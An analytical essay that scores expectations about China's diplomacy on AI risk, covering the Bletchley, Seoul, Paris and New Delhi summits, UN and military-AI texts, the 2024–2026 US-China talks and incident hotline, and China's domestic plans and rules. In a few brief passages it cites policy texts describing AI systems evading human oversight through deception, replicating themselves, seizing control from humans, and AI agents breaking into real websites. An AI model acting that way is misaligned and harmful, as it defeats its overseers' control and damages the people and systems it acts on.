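Wu attended the summit. On the first morning he shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and called for cooperation against the unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). NBC DFW quotes the official translation of his speech, in which he offered Chinese support for an "international mechanism" with broad participation.

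In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed to two passages in Wu's speech. In one, Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits Chinese developers and which some Westerners had come to see as dangerous. In the other, he said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls.

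China then joined the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Despite its diplomatic tone, the declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. But it lets each country classify risks according to "national circumstances" and calls for cooperation through existing international forums, which would suit a government that wanted no foreign interference in its rules.

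Accounts differ on whether China took part in the second day. On 2 November Reuters reported that Chinese representatives were not included in that day's talks. A day later, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* quoted the Chinese science ministry as saying that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. He had not appeared in the handshakes or the group photograph. The British government would not comment on individual countries. Dowden had said on the first day that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of "like-minded" countries.

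*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* says that Wu attended the closed meetings of government leaders. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a later account from CSIS, another Washington think tank, suggests a narrower role. It notes that the Seoul organizers followed the British invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Wu may have met with the ministers and missed the leaders' session on testing, but the published accounts don't settle this. Beijing had reason to publicize his presence, while London had reason to keep quiet about it. Wu's speech on the opening day is enough to support the first verdict either way.

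The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments that agreed on 2 November to work together on testing new models before and after release: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China is not on the list, and its science ministry declined to tell Reuters why it had not agreed to the proposal.

The predictions that China would not come to Bletchley and would not sign the declaration were wrong, while the prediction that it would not join testing arrangements was right. But China's absence from the testing agreement is little evidence of its attitude to AI risk. Of the 29 participants in the declaration, 18 stayed out of the agreement or never had the chance to join it, including India, Brazil, Israel and the Netherlands, and nobody takes the Dutch absence as a sign of indifference to AI risk.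 The agreement also refers to cooperation among governments "with aligned interests", so it is doubtful whether Britain wanted China in it.

The September report that Sunak intended to keep Chinese officials out of half of the summit came closer to what happened than anything else published beforehand.

### Seoul: present but not on the list

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two texts from leaders and one from ministers. All three appear with their signatories in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

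The leaders' texts came from the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. They included a statement of intent to build an international network for the science of AI safety. China's absence from this session is not evidence of a refusal, given the invitation list.

The ministers' meeting is more revealing because China took part but did not sign the resulting statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, confirms that China took part, and the statement lists 27 countries and the EU but not China. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same on the day. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024), however, wrote that Chinese representatives had signed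 ministerial and business statements. The official list is the better authority on who signed the ministerial statement. The business statement is a separate matter, because a Chinese company did sign safety commitments in Seoul.

Unlike the testing agreement, the Seoul ministerial statement had nearly everyone else's support. Of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, all but China, Brazil and Ireland joined it. The Asia Business Daily names 17 participants in the ministers' session, and only China did not join the statement.

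China may have refused to sign the Seoul text for several reasons. The text is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about loss of control, mentioning that a system could evade human oversight through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation". It also commits ministers to work on thresholds above which a risk counts as severe, promotes outside evaluation of frontier models and gives a leading role to AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have. Its reference to human rights and fundamental freedoms may also have been an obstacle. The refusal doesn't show which passage, if any, China objected to.

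The pessimistic prediction that China would not sign was wrong in November 2023 and right in May 2024. The prediction that China would not attend was wrong both times, and the prediction that it would not join testing arrangements was right both times. China was not among the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

Seoul is the best evidence that pessimists have from the summits, because the statement China refused there was non-binding and easy to sign.

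### Paris and New Delhi: the Americans change places

France held the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name. Xi sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who ranked well above Wu. China and dozens of other governments signed the final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation and too much worry about safety. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

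China signed the Paris summit statement and the United States did not. Someone who predicted in 2023 that one of them would refuse to sign a summit text would have been right, but would probably have expected it to be China. The split is weak evidence of how either government viewed the dangers of AI, because the statement was mostly about access, jobs, energy and the digital divide. It covered frontier risks much less than the Bletchley text did, and some people who worried about those risks disliked it for that reason. A government could sign it without any concern about loss of control, or refuse it because it was too weak.

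India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, moved further toward development and adoption. This time China and the United States both endorsed the declaration, along with more than 80 other governments and organizations. The American endorsement came within days of a speech in which Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions conflicted little because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

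The prediction that China would not sign was wrong for both Paris and New Delhi. The prediction that China would not come was wrong for Paris, but it is safer to leave it unscored for New Delhi. China endorsed the text there, but a government can do that without sending anyone of note, and the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, when Chinese officials kept a low profile. The question about testing hardly applies to either summit, since neither opened a new scheme for governments to test frontier models together.

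### The United Nations and military AI

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States introduced the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. China introduced the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States supported it.

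When a resolution passes without a vote, a member state only has to keep quiet. Sponsorship takes slightly more effort, so China's part in these texts is evidence against the idea that it avoids AI diplomacy. It is much weaker evidence about China's view of AI's dangers, because the July resolution is about access to technology, a long-standing Chinese theme that fits Wu's remark at Bletchley about every nation's right to develop AI.

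The record on military AI is more uneven. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, and the results have to be read one text at a time:

- **The Hague, February 2023:** China and the United States both endorsed a short "call to action".
- **Seoul, September 2024:** The United States endorsed a longer "blueprint for action" and China did not.
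- **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026:** Neither country endorsed the final document, and only about 35 of the 85 or so governments present did.

According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), the 2024 blueprint stressed international law, human oversight and risk assessment. The foundation thought China had declined to sign it "likely for strategic reasons". India and Israel also attended without signing, and the organizers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

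China refused to sign the blueprint, which included support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed that same principle with Biden. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that a government rejects any particular sentence in a text, because it may have refused to sign over the forum, the co-signatories or other paragraphs.

### The record in one table

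The table covers the joint texts from all these meetings. "Joined" means a government signed or endorsed a text, was listed as supporting it or, for UN texts, took part in the consensus.

| Text | China present? | China joined? | US present? | US joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
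| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Accounts differ | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution introduced by the US, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution introduced by China, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
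| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China joined six of the 11 texts and the United States joined nine. Up to the end of 2024, the United States had joined all eight and China four. Since then, the United States has joined one of three and China two. Three texts are too few to establish a trend, and the change of administration in Washington in January 2025 explains the drop in American participation better than any change in how dangerous the technology looked.

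China's total also depends on which texts are counted. The testing agreement and the Seoul leaders' texts came from select meetings for like-minded governments, and without them China's record is six out of nine. A critic could just as fairly remove the two UN resolutions instead, because they passed without a vote, which would make it four out of nine. On either count, China has not always stayed away, but its record is too mixed to show that it can be relied on to sign.

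### If attending is cheap, what does it show?

Within days of the Bletchley summit, Drexel objected that joining discussions of AI safety might benefit Beijing in ways unrelated to fear, at the very least by buying time for its own AI development. He thought that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together at the summit would "miss the forest for the trees", since Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on Chinese AI. He also reported that American diplomats commonly complain that China subordinates shared problems such as climate change and space debris to its rivalry with the United States.

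A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described Raimondo and Wu sharing a stage as "hardly new" and cited UNESCO's November 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. That example is weaker than it looks because the United States had left UNESCO and did not rejoin until 2023.

There is good evidence for the prestige motive. Global Times presented the invitation as proof of China's "indispensable" role, and a scholar it interviewed, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said that China could hold a more influential summit of its own. The science ministry's haste to announce that Wu had been present on the second day also looks like concern for status. The American endorsement in New Delhi shows that a government can sign a declaration with little consequence while openly rejecting the purpose behind it.

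The objection is right that attending Bletchley doesn't prove China was concerned about AI risk, but the forecast that China would stay away was still wrong. If attending demanded little and brought prestige, anyone who thinks Beijing cares only about advantage should have predicted with some confidence that it would come. Those who predicted absence misjudged either what attending would demand or the government itself. Prestige is a reasonable explanation for China's attendance, but anyone who offers it after forecasting a refusal has changed their claim.

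Prestige also leaves part of the table unexplained. A government that signed anything that brought it credit without binding it would have signed the Seoul ministerial statement and the REAIM blueprint. China attended both meetings but declined to sign. Its decisions seem to have depended on what the texts said, or at least on who else backed them. The texts it joined were mostly open to a wide range of countries, and most of them gave prominence to development. The ones it declined in 2024 called for more outside scrutiny or gave more detail on how governments should behave. That pattern fits a government protecting its freedom of action, whatever it believes about the danger.

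A year after Bletchley, Singer (2024) offered another reply in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. Singer pointed out that Chinese leaders had kept praising the summit, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had explicitly called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. If Bletchley had been only a photo opportunity, Beijing could have dropped the subject afterwards, especially as its delegate was left out of the photograph. Still, remarks commit a government to even less than signatures do, and a government that hoped to lead on AI governance would also have kept making them.

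The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement are the two summit texts that deal most directly with loss of control. China joined the Bletchley Declaration but declined to join the Seoul statement six months later, even though Chinese officials had, if anything, become more willing to talk about the danger in the meantime. Whether China signs a joint declaration is therefore a good test of forecasts about its diplomacy, but a poor guide to how much Beijing fears losing control of AI.

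## Scoring expectations about talks between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the two governments are a harder test of Beijing's willingness to engage on AI risk than summits, where China can join dozens of other countries in signing a text, because its only counterpart in the talks is the country that restricts its access to chips. People have tended to expect either that Beijing would refuse to discuss AI risk with Washington or that the discussion would reveal a shared alarm.

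Nobody is known to have published a dated forecast that Beijing would refuse to cooperate, so the verdicts here, like those on Bletchley, judge the claim rather than a forecaster. A government can also refuse only in part. It can meet but agree on nothing, agree on a sentence but build nothing to support it, or set up a hotline but accept no limit on its own AI.

The expectation of shared alarm consists of two claims: that both governments would publicly treat severe AI accidents as a common problem, and that both would name loss of control as the danger. There is no way to score whether officials were alarmed in private.

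### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and both governments announced official talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had also seemed serious about an emergency channel, a "red phone for AI". The newspaper does not name the source of that impression, and the two governments took nearly three years to agree on such a channel.

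American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. By their account, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to American export controls.

China's own account was more positive. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Chinese state radio, described a thorough and constructive exchange on technological risks, global governance and ways to support AI development. It added that Beijing had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

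The two accounts agree that China complained about the restrictions, so that is safe to accept. China's dismissal of runaway AI is less certain. None of the four sources is named, and some or all of them were probably American, since their story is one of American disappointment. If they came from the same delegation, they aren't independent witnesses, and all four were recalling a meeting from two years earlier. But China's account doesn't contradict them, because "technological risks" could mean almost anything. Their story also fits what China did in Seoul later in the month of the meeting, when it declined to join a ministerial statement that described loss of control in some detail.

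The Geneva talks disproved the expectation that Beijing would not meet with Washington. They are also evidence against the view that the two governments shared an alarm about AI, even if one ignores what unnamed participants said, because China's public account of the talks named no severe danger.

### One sentence in Lima

When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is a much broader promise. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the communications links and strike planning. What the leaders affirmed would allow AI in all of these, as long as a person made the final decision.

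Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". It disproves the idea that Beijing would never agree with Washington on a text about AI, but it constrains the two governments only slightly. Neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so neither visibly gave anything up, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

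### Who let the talks lapse

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that no further talks followed the Geneva talks for more than two years. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2025, someone who knew only that the talks had not resumed could have concluded that China had refused to continue.

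Sullivan blames Washington for the break in talks. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue, but that its view of AI was "far more laissez-faire" and it didn't seem interested. He is not a neutral judge of his successors, and his explanation doesn't cover the eight months between Geneva and the end of Biden's term, when there was also no second round. Still, there is no known report that Beijing turned down an American invitation during the break. Either government could have caused the break, so it is poor evidence that China refused to talk.

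### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. That may have been true of most of them, but it was a poor guide to what the president would do. At the summit, according to Xiao, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

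The Los Angeles Times attributed the preparatory contacts to "shared alarm" in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model. The evidence of alarm in Beijing is thin, since the article quotes no Chinese official. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". But he was talking about their shortage of computing power and their doubts about ever catching up. Despair at falling behind differs from fear of what the model might do, and it could just as well lead to more racing.

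The dialogue began in September as part of the trade negotiations. Before the meeting in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was willing to discuss shared risks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and expected to cover both open and closed models. The Chinese news site Guancha, citing Axios, reported that trade and rare earths were on the same agenda. Both governments had assigned AI risk to the officials who negotiate tariffs and minerals, two years after the Americans were disappointed in Geneva when the Chinese moved from AI risk to economic restrictions.

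The news of a hotline came out in stages:

- **21 September:** Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents, as reported in iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).
- **24 September:** China's commerce ministry confirmed that a "first" dialogue on AI had taken place within the trade talks. The short report by the financial news outlet Yicai does not mention a hotline.
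- **26 September:** After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced the channel.

Bessent's claim therefore rested on his word alone for five days, until Beijing confirmed it.

The two announcements matched closely in substance. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House both described a channel for AI incidents, a dialogue about risks and benefits, and a further exchange in November. However, the White House said the leaders had decided to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI". Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American side regarded the November session as the inaugural one. The Chinese commerce ministry called the September dialogue the "first", a word Chinese state radio had already used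 for the 2024 talks in Geneva. Anyone who measures progress by counting rounds of talks has to decide which of these to include.

Neither announcement mentioned loss of control, but comments surrounding them did. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject for later talks, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* was the most specific Chinese text. Published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, it proposed that the two countries first agree on which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

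This is far from "almost theoretical". By then AI agents had broken into real websites, including an Australian government data portal, and the danger was easier to take seriously. The commentary cites people close to the Chinese negotiators only to say that time had been short in September and that specifics would have to wait until November, so the list of topics may be the writer's own. Xiao, a Tsinghua scholar, had complained at the start of September that Beijing had set out no clear public agenda and was letting the Americans shape the discussion. She had little to gain from criticizing her own government, so her complaint deserves some weight.

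Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Neither is known to have published a definition of an incident or named the office that would receive notifications.

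### Shenzhen and the missing round

On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to advanced chips. Global Times reported that two Chinese ministries had objected. The new rules were not enough to make Beijing refuse to discuss AI with Washington. Xi met Trump and raised AI himself, with his usual phrase about keeping it under human control.

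Bessent's claim that the two leaders also agreed on human involvement in military decisions is imprecise. In his CNBC interview of 20 November, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at others that it covered only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation". The broadest version would affect a drone that picks its own target, while the narrowest might require only that a general approve the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump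 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, noted that Washington had still not released its own account a day after the meeting. Bessent was right about the hotline in September, which is a reason to take him seriously even without a written statement. Beijing confirmed that claim within days, but it is not known to have confirmed the military understanding, which for now remains an American claim.

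It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, a photograph caption in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month, so the leaders' meeting was apparently not a substitute for it. There is no known report that the session was held, postponed or cancelled. Other Chinese and American officials met twice that month to discuss military crises, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gives the dates and cities of both meetings. The lack of similar details for the AI round is a reason to doubt that it went ahead as planned, but a short or virtual session could easily have gone unnoticed.

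The G20 summit in Miami has provided no evidence so far. On 3 December, The Korea Times described the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, planned for mid-December at the summit, as still to come.

### The verdicts

The table scores each degree of refusal on evidence up to 3 December 2026, followed by the expectation of shared alarm.

| Expectation | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing will not meet Washington to discuss AI risk. | Fails if officials from both governments hold talks on it. | Failed |
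| Beijing will not agree on words. | Fails if both governments publish the same commitment about AI. | Failed |
| Beijing will not agree to a mechanism. | Fails if both governments announce a standing channel or dialogue. | Failed |
| The incident channel will not be working by 3 December 2026. | Fails if both governments have named contact points or reported using it. | Cannot be scored |
| Beijing will not accept a limit. | Fails if both governments publish a commitment that makes China give up something in AI that it was doing or planning. | Held up |
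| Talks will show shared alarm. | Holds up if both governments treat severe AI accidents as a common problem and both name loss of control in their accounts of the talks; holds up in part if they do only one of these. | Held up in part |

The Geneva talks settled whether the two governments would meet, and Lima settled whether they would agree on a statement. The mechanism did not come until September 2026, so a prediction in 2024 that there would be none by the end of 2025 would have been right.

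Whether the channel works cannot be scored because the evidence that would settle it isn't public. Governments don't always announce who staffs a hotline, and an announced agreement to set one up doesn't prove that a staffed line exists.

The expectation of shared alarm was partly right, but only from 2026. By agreeing to a channel for incidents, both governments accepted that AI accidents could become a problem between them. But the shared texts didn't name the danger. Xi spoke of guarding against risks, whereas Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", although he added that "we have to be careful".

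The expectation that Beijing would not accept limits holds up only if the Lima sentence is treated as mere words. Someone who counts any promise not to use AI in a certain way as a limit would say the expectation failed. Counting only limits that change what China does seems better here, because that is usually what people mean when they doubt that Beijing would accept limits.

### Does Beijing see every limit as a trap?

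Sullivan explained the disappointment in Geneva by saying that the Chinese "naturally view" American proposals to limit or restrict a capability "as being a trap". He said this in May 2026, when he already knew about Lima and regarded it as a success, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the two. His explanation can therefore be scored as a forecast only against events after that date.

If Sullivan's view is right, Beijing will reject a limit proposed by Washington, or strip it of content, even when the capability it covers is dangerous. Beijing could still agree to meet or to open a hotline, because neither restricts what China can build. The agreements of May and September 2026 are therefore not evidence against Sullivan's view, although they would refute a cruder claim that China trusts nothing the Americans suggest.

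The Lima agreement is slight evidence against the word "any" in his statement, because Beijing accepted a restriction there on the use of a capability. But the restriction was easy to accept, since Chinese official texts had been calling for human control of AI since 2021 and Xi was agreeing to something close to his own government's language.

The Shenzhen understanding would be a much better test if it were confirmed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Requiring a person to approve every major action would take away some of that speed. If Beijing published such a rule after an American proposal, that would be strong evidence against Sullivan's reading. Beijing has instead published a general phrase with no military limit, as he would expect. But the Americans have no written version either,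 and few people would conclude that Washington fears a trap.

Sullivan gave another explanation in the same interview, saying that the Chinese were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that human-level general AI was near and would transform everything. They therefore found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". If that was the obstacle, real accidents should make Beijing more willing to deal with the danger. If Beijing instead suspects a trap, accidents may lead it to join talks but shouldn't make it more willing to accept limits.

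Events since May fit the first explanation well on talks, but they reveal little about limits. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and Washington has hardly proposed any limits for Beijing to accept or refuse. The verdict on limits is therefore also weaker evidence of China's attitude.

American skeptics, including Remler, distrust Beijing in turn. They suspect it will plead weakness in AI talks and come away with concessions. The Los Angeles Times cites two precedents, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under Obama, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. This suspicion is much like Sullivan's theory with the countries reversed. If each government thinks the other's proposals are traps, they will probably meet, set up a hotline and avoid limits, as the record so far suggests,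 whatever either believes about the dangers of AI.

A proposal that restricted American developers first would better distinguish between the explanations. A cap on the size of the largest training runs might have that effect, since American companies have more computing power. If Beijing rejected even that, Sullivan's reading would gain a good deal of support. Acceptance would count against his reading, but it wouldn't prove that China was afraid of AI, because a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader.

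### Is September near the ceiling?

After the Washington summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that its limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship can allow, according to VOA's paraphrase. He reasoned that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to restrict themselves. He still thought dialogue was useful for understanding the risks and building confidence.

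Other specialists also had modest expectations. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA she expected no major breakthroughs in November. Her forecast held up in Shenzhen, unless Beijing confirms the military understanding. Her colleague Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. No treaty has appeared, but his forecast cannot yet be scored because it has no deadline.

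McGuire's judgment has no deadline either, and a claim that something "may" be close to a maximum can hardly be wrong. It becomes testable if one removes the hedge and fixes the terms now, before the outcome is known:

- **Deadline:** 31 December 2027, or the day Trump or Xi leaves office if that comes first, since McGuire was speaking of the current relationship.
- **It fails** if both governments publish a commitment to test AI models jointly, or a limit on building, releasing or using AI that goes beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.
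- **It holds up** if they publish neither.
- **What doesn't count against it:** further meetings, a definition of an "incident", or rules for how quickly to report one. These would only put the September agreement into practice.

Under these terms, McGuire would be wrong if both governments put the military understanding in writing as Bessent described it. A Chinese text alone would not be enough. The governments' next opportunity to do so is the meeting in Miami.

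## Scoring the claim that China treats AI only as a race

The race-only claim is about what China's leaders want at home, not what they will agree to with foreigners at summits and talks. In its strict form, it means they aren't concerned about danger at all. People who make the claim often start from the plan that the State Council published in July 2017, so the plan is a good place to start checking it.

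### The plan of July 2017

Many lines in the plan support the view that China treats AI as a race. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and promises to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It aims for the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It also wants AI to strengthen national defence and help keep society stable, for instance by detecting shifts in the public mood early.

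In the same opening section, the State Council warned that AI could disrupt employment, privacy, the law and international relations, and told officials to minimize the risks while developing the technology vigorously. It also set targets for regulation, with ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, a first body of AI law and the ability to assess and control AI security by 2025, and a more comprehensive legal system by 2030.

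Few of these dangers are catastrophic. The State Council told regulators to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The passage that comes closest to addressing loss of control is probably its promise to study "robot alienation" with other countries. The council did not explain the term.

The plan contradicts the strict race-only claim only in words, and it is better evidence for the milder claim that development came first. It set industry targets in yuan, but its targets for regulation used words such as "initial" and "more comprehensive", so they were easy to meet. Officials met the 2025 regulation target, since by then China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, though no general AI law.

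The industry seems to have done even better. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) said China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan (*Full text*, official English version). If he meant the industries covered by the plan, they reached the 2030 target four years early.

### What the early analysts wrote

Elsa Kania helped translate the plan, and she opened the introduction to *Battlefield Singularity*, her study of the Chinese military, with the plan's line about international competition. Kania (2017) wrote that the Chinese military wanted to overtake the United States in AI, and she expected legal and ethical concerns to constrain it less than they would the American military. She found little discussion of such concerns in Chinese officers' writings. China had called for international regulation of fully autonomous weapons at the United Nations in December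 2016, but she doubted that its military would act accordingly.

Yet Kania thought the Chinese military was "likely concerned with issues of controllability", warned that its members probably disagreed with one another, and named AI safety as a field where cooperation with China was worthwhile. Her forecast that it "could" prove more willing to take humans out of the loop is too hedged to score, but her guess about controllability has held up well. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of arguments by Chinese defence experts, finds that many of them express misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in military settings, contrary to some American accounts. However, experts who publish may be more cautious than the commanders they advise.

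In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) went further than Kania and called it a myth that there was "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety in China. His main example was a 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and others, which called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At its launch seminar, a law school dean said that people should embrace AI rather than worry excessively, while another legal scholar wanted to deal with the problems in advance.

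Ding also gave evidence on the other side. Of more than 150 people at a leading Western conference on beneficial AI in 2017, only one worked at a Chinese institution. Only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons were based at one. Ding thanked Brian Tse for these points, and Tse argued in 2025 that China was taking AI safety seriously. The points are compatible with his later view, because little contact with Western safety researchers in 2018 doesn't prove a lack of concern, and much changed in seven years.

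Ding's modest claim that substantive discussion was "emerging" held up. *The Bostrom of China*, an early issue of his ChinAI newsletter, summarized an essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who regarded superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao wanted designers to build into AI systems a kind of self-destruct bomb that would go off if a system tried to modify its own programming.

Gregory Allen wrote in a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) that Chinese officials had begun to raise the danger of an AI arms race at diplomatic meetings and to call for new international norms. An unnamed official told him he feared that an incident with a drone could lead to unintended escalation, according to Vincent (2019) in The Verge. That danger is severe and has nothing to do with censorship. But the United States was ahead, so Chinese officials also had a reason to tell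 an American that arms races are dangerous. Allen also reported that Xi still wanted world leadership and self-reliance in AI, though a government can want those things and still fear an accidental war.

The National Security Commission on AI wanted the United States to compete much harder with China, but its 2021 final report also recommended seeking a commitment from China and Russia that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. There would be little point in asking for this if Beijing gave the dangers of AI no weight. Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden in Lima in 2024.

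Marc Andreessen's essay of June 2023 made the most sweeping of the five claims about Chinese motives. He wrote that China's Communist Party saw AI only as a means of controlling the population, which is a different claim from saying that it saw AI only as a race. The 2017 plan's passage on social stability gives him some support. But his claim failed, because a government with no other motive would not have set targets for a trillion-yuan industry or promoted AI in medicine and farming.

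None of the five is known to have made the strict claim that China treats AI only as a race, and Ding and Allen published evidence against it before 2020. It is easier to find people attributing this claim to others than making it themselves, as with the claim that China does not care about AI safety.

### How concern moved from scientists to Xi

Sheehan dates the first warnings from China's scientific elite to about 2020, when Andrew Yao began to mention AI safety in public talks. Gao Wen's paper on self-improving AI followed a year later. These warnings are almost entirely about severe risk, but they are weak evidence of the leadership's views. Senior officials had long said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and China's own control over the technology.

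The release of ChatGPT brought scientists and policy advisers closer together. In October 2023, Yao co-wrote a paper with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper warned of human extinction and urged large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Lan Xue, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. By then, the argument had clearly reached people who advise the Chinese government, though that does not mean it was accepted.

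The first binding rules, those of 2022, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their recommendation algorithms and deepfake tools. According to Sheehan, the evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that violated citizens' economic and social rights. Later rules extended the approach to generative AI. The rules are strong evidence of concern about political stability, some evidence of concern about consumer protection, and very weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

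But even censorship counts against the race-only claim. China makes its developers test chatbots for violations of "core socialist values", which takes time and makes the products less useful. A government that cared only about overtaking the United States would not require this. China's leaders evidently think some dangers justify slowing companies down, even if those dangers are mostly to the leaders themselves.

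Standards and guidance address severe risk more directly. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, described a future in which AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. The second version added the "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. So far, China's most specific texts on loss of control, including both versions of this framework, have been non-binding, and its binding rules have mainly covered content.

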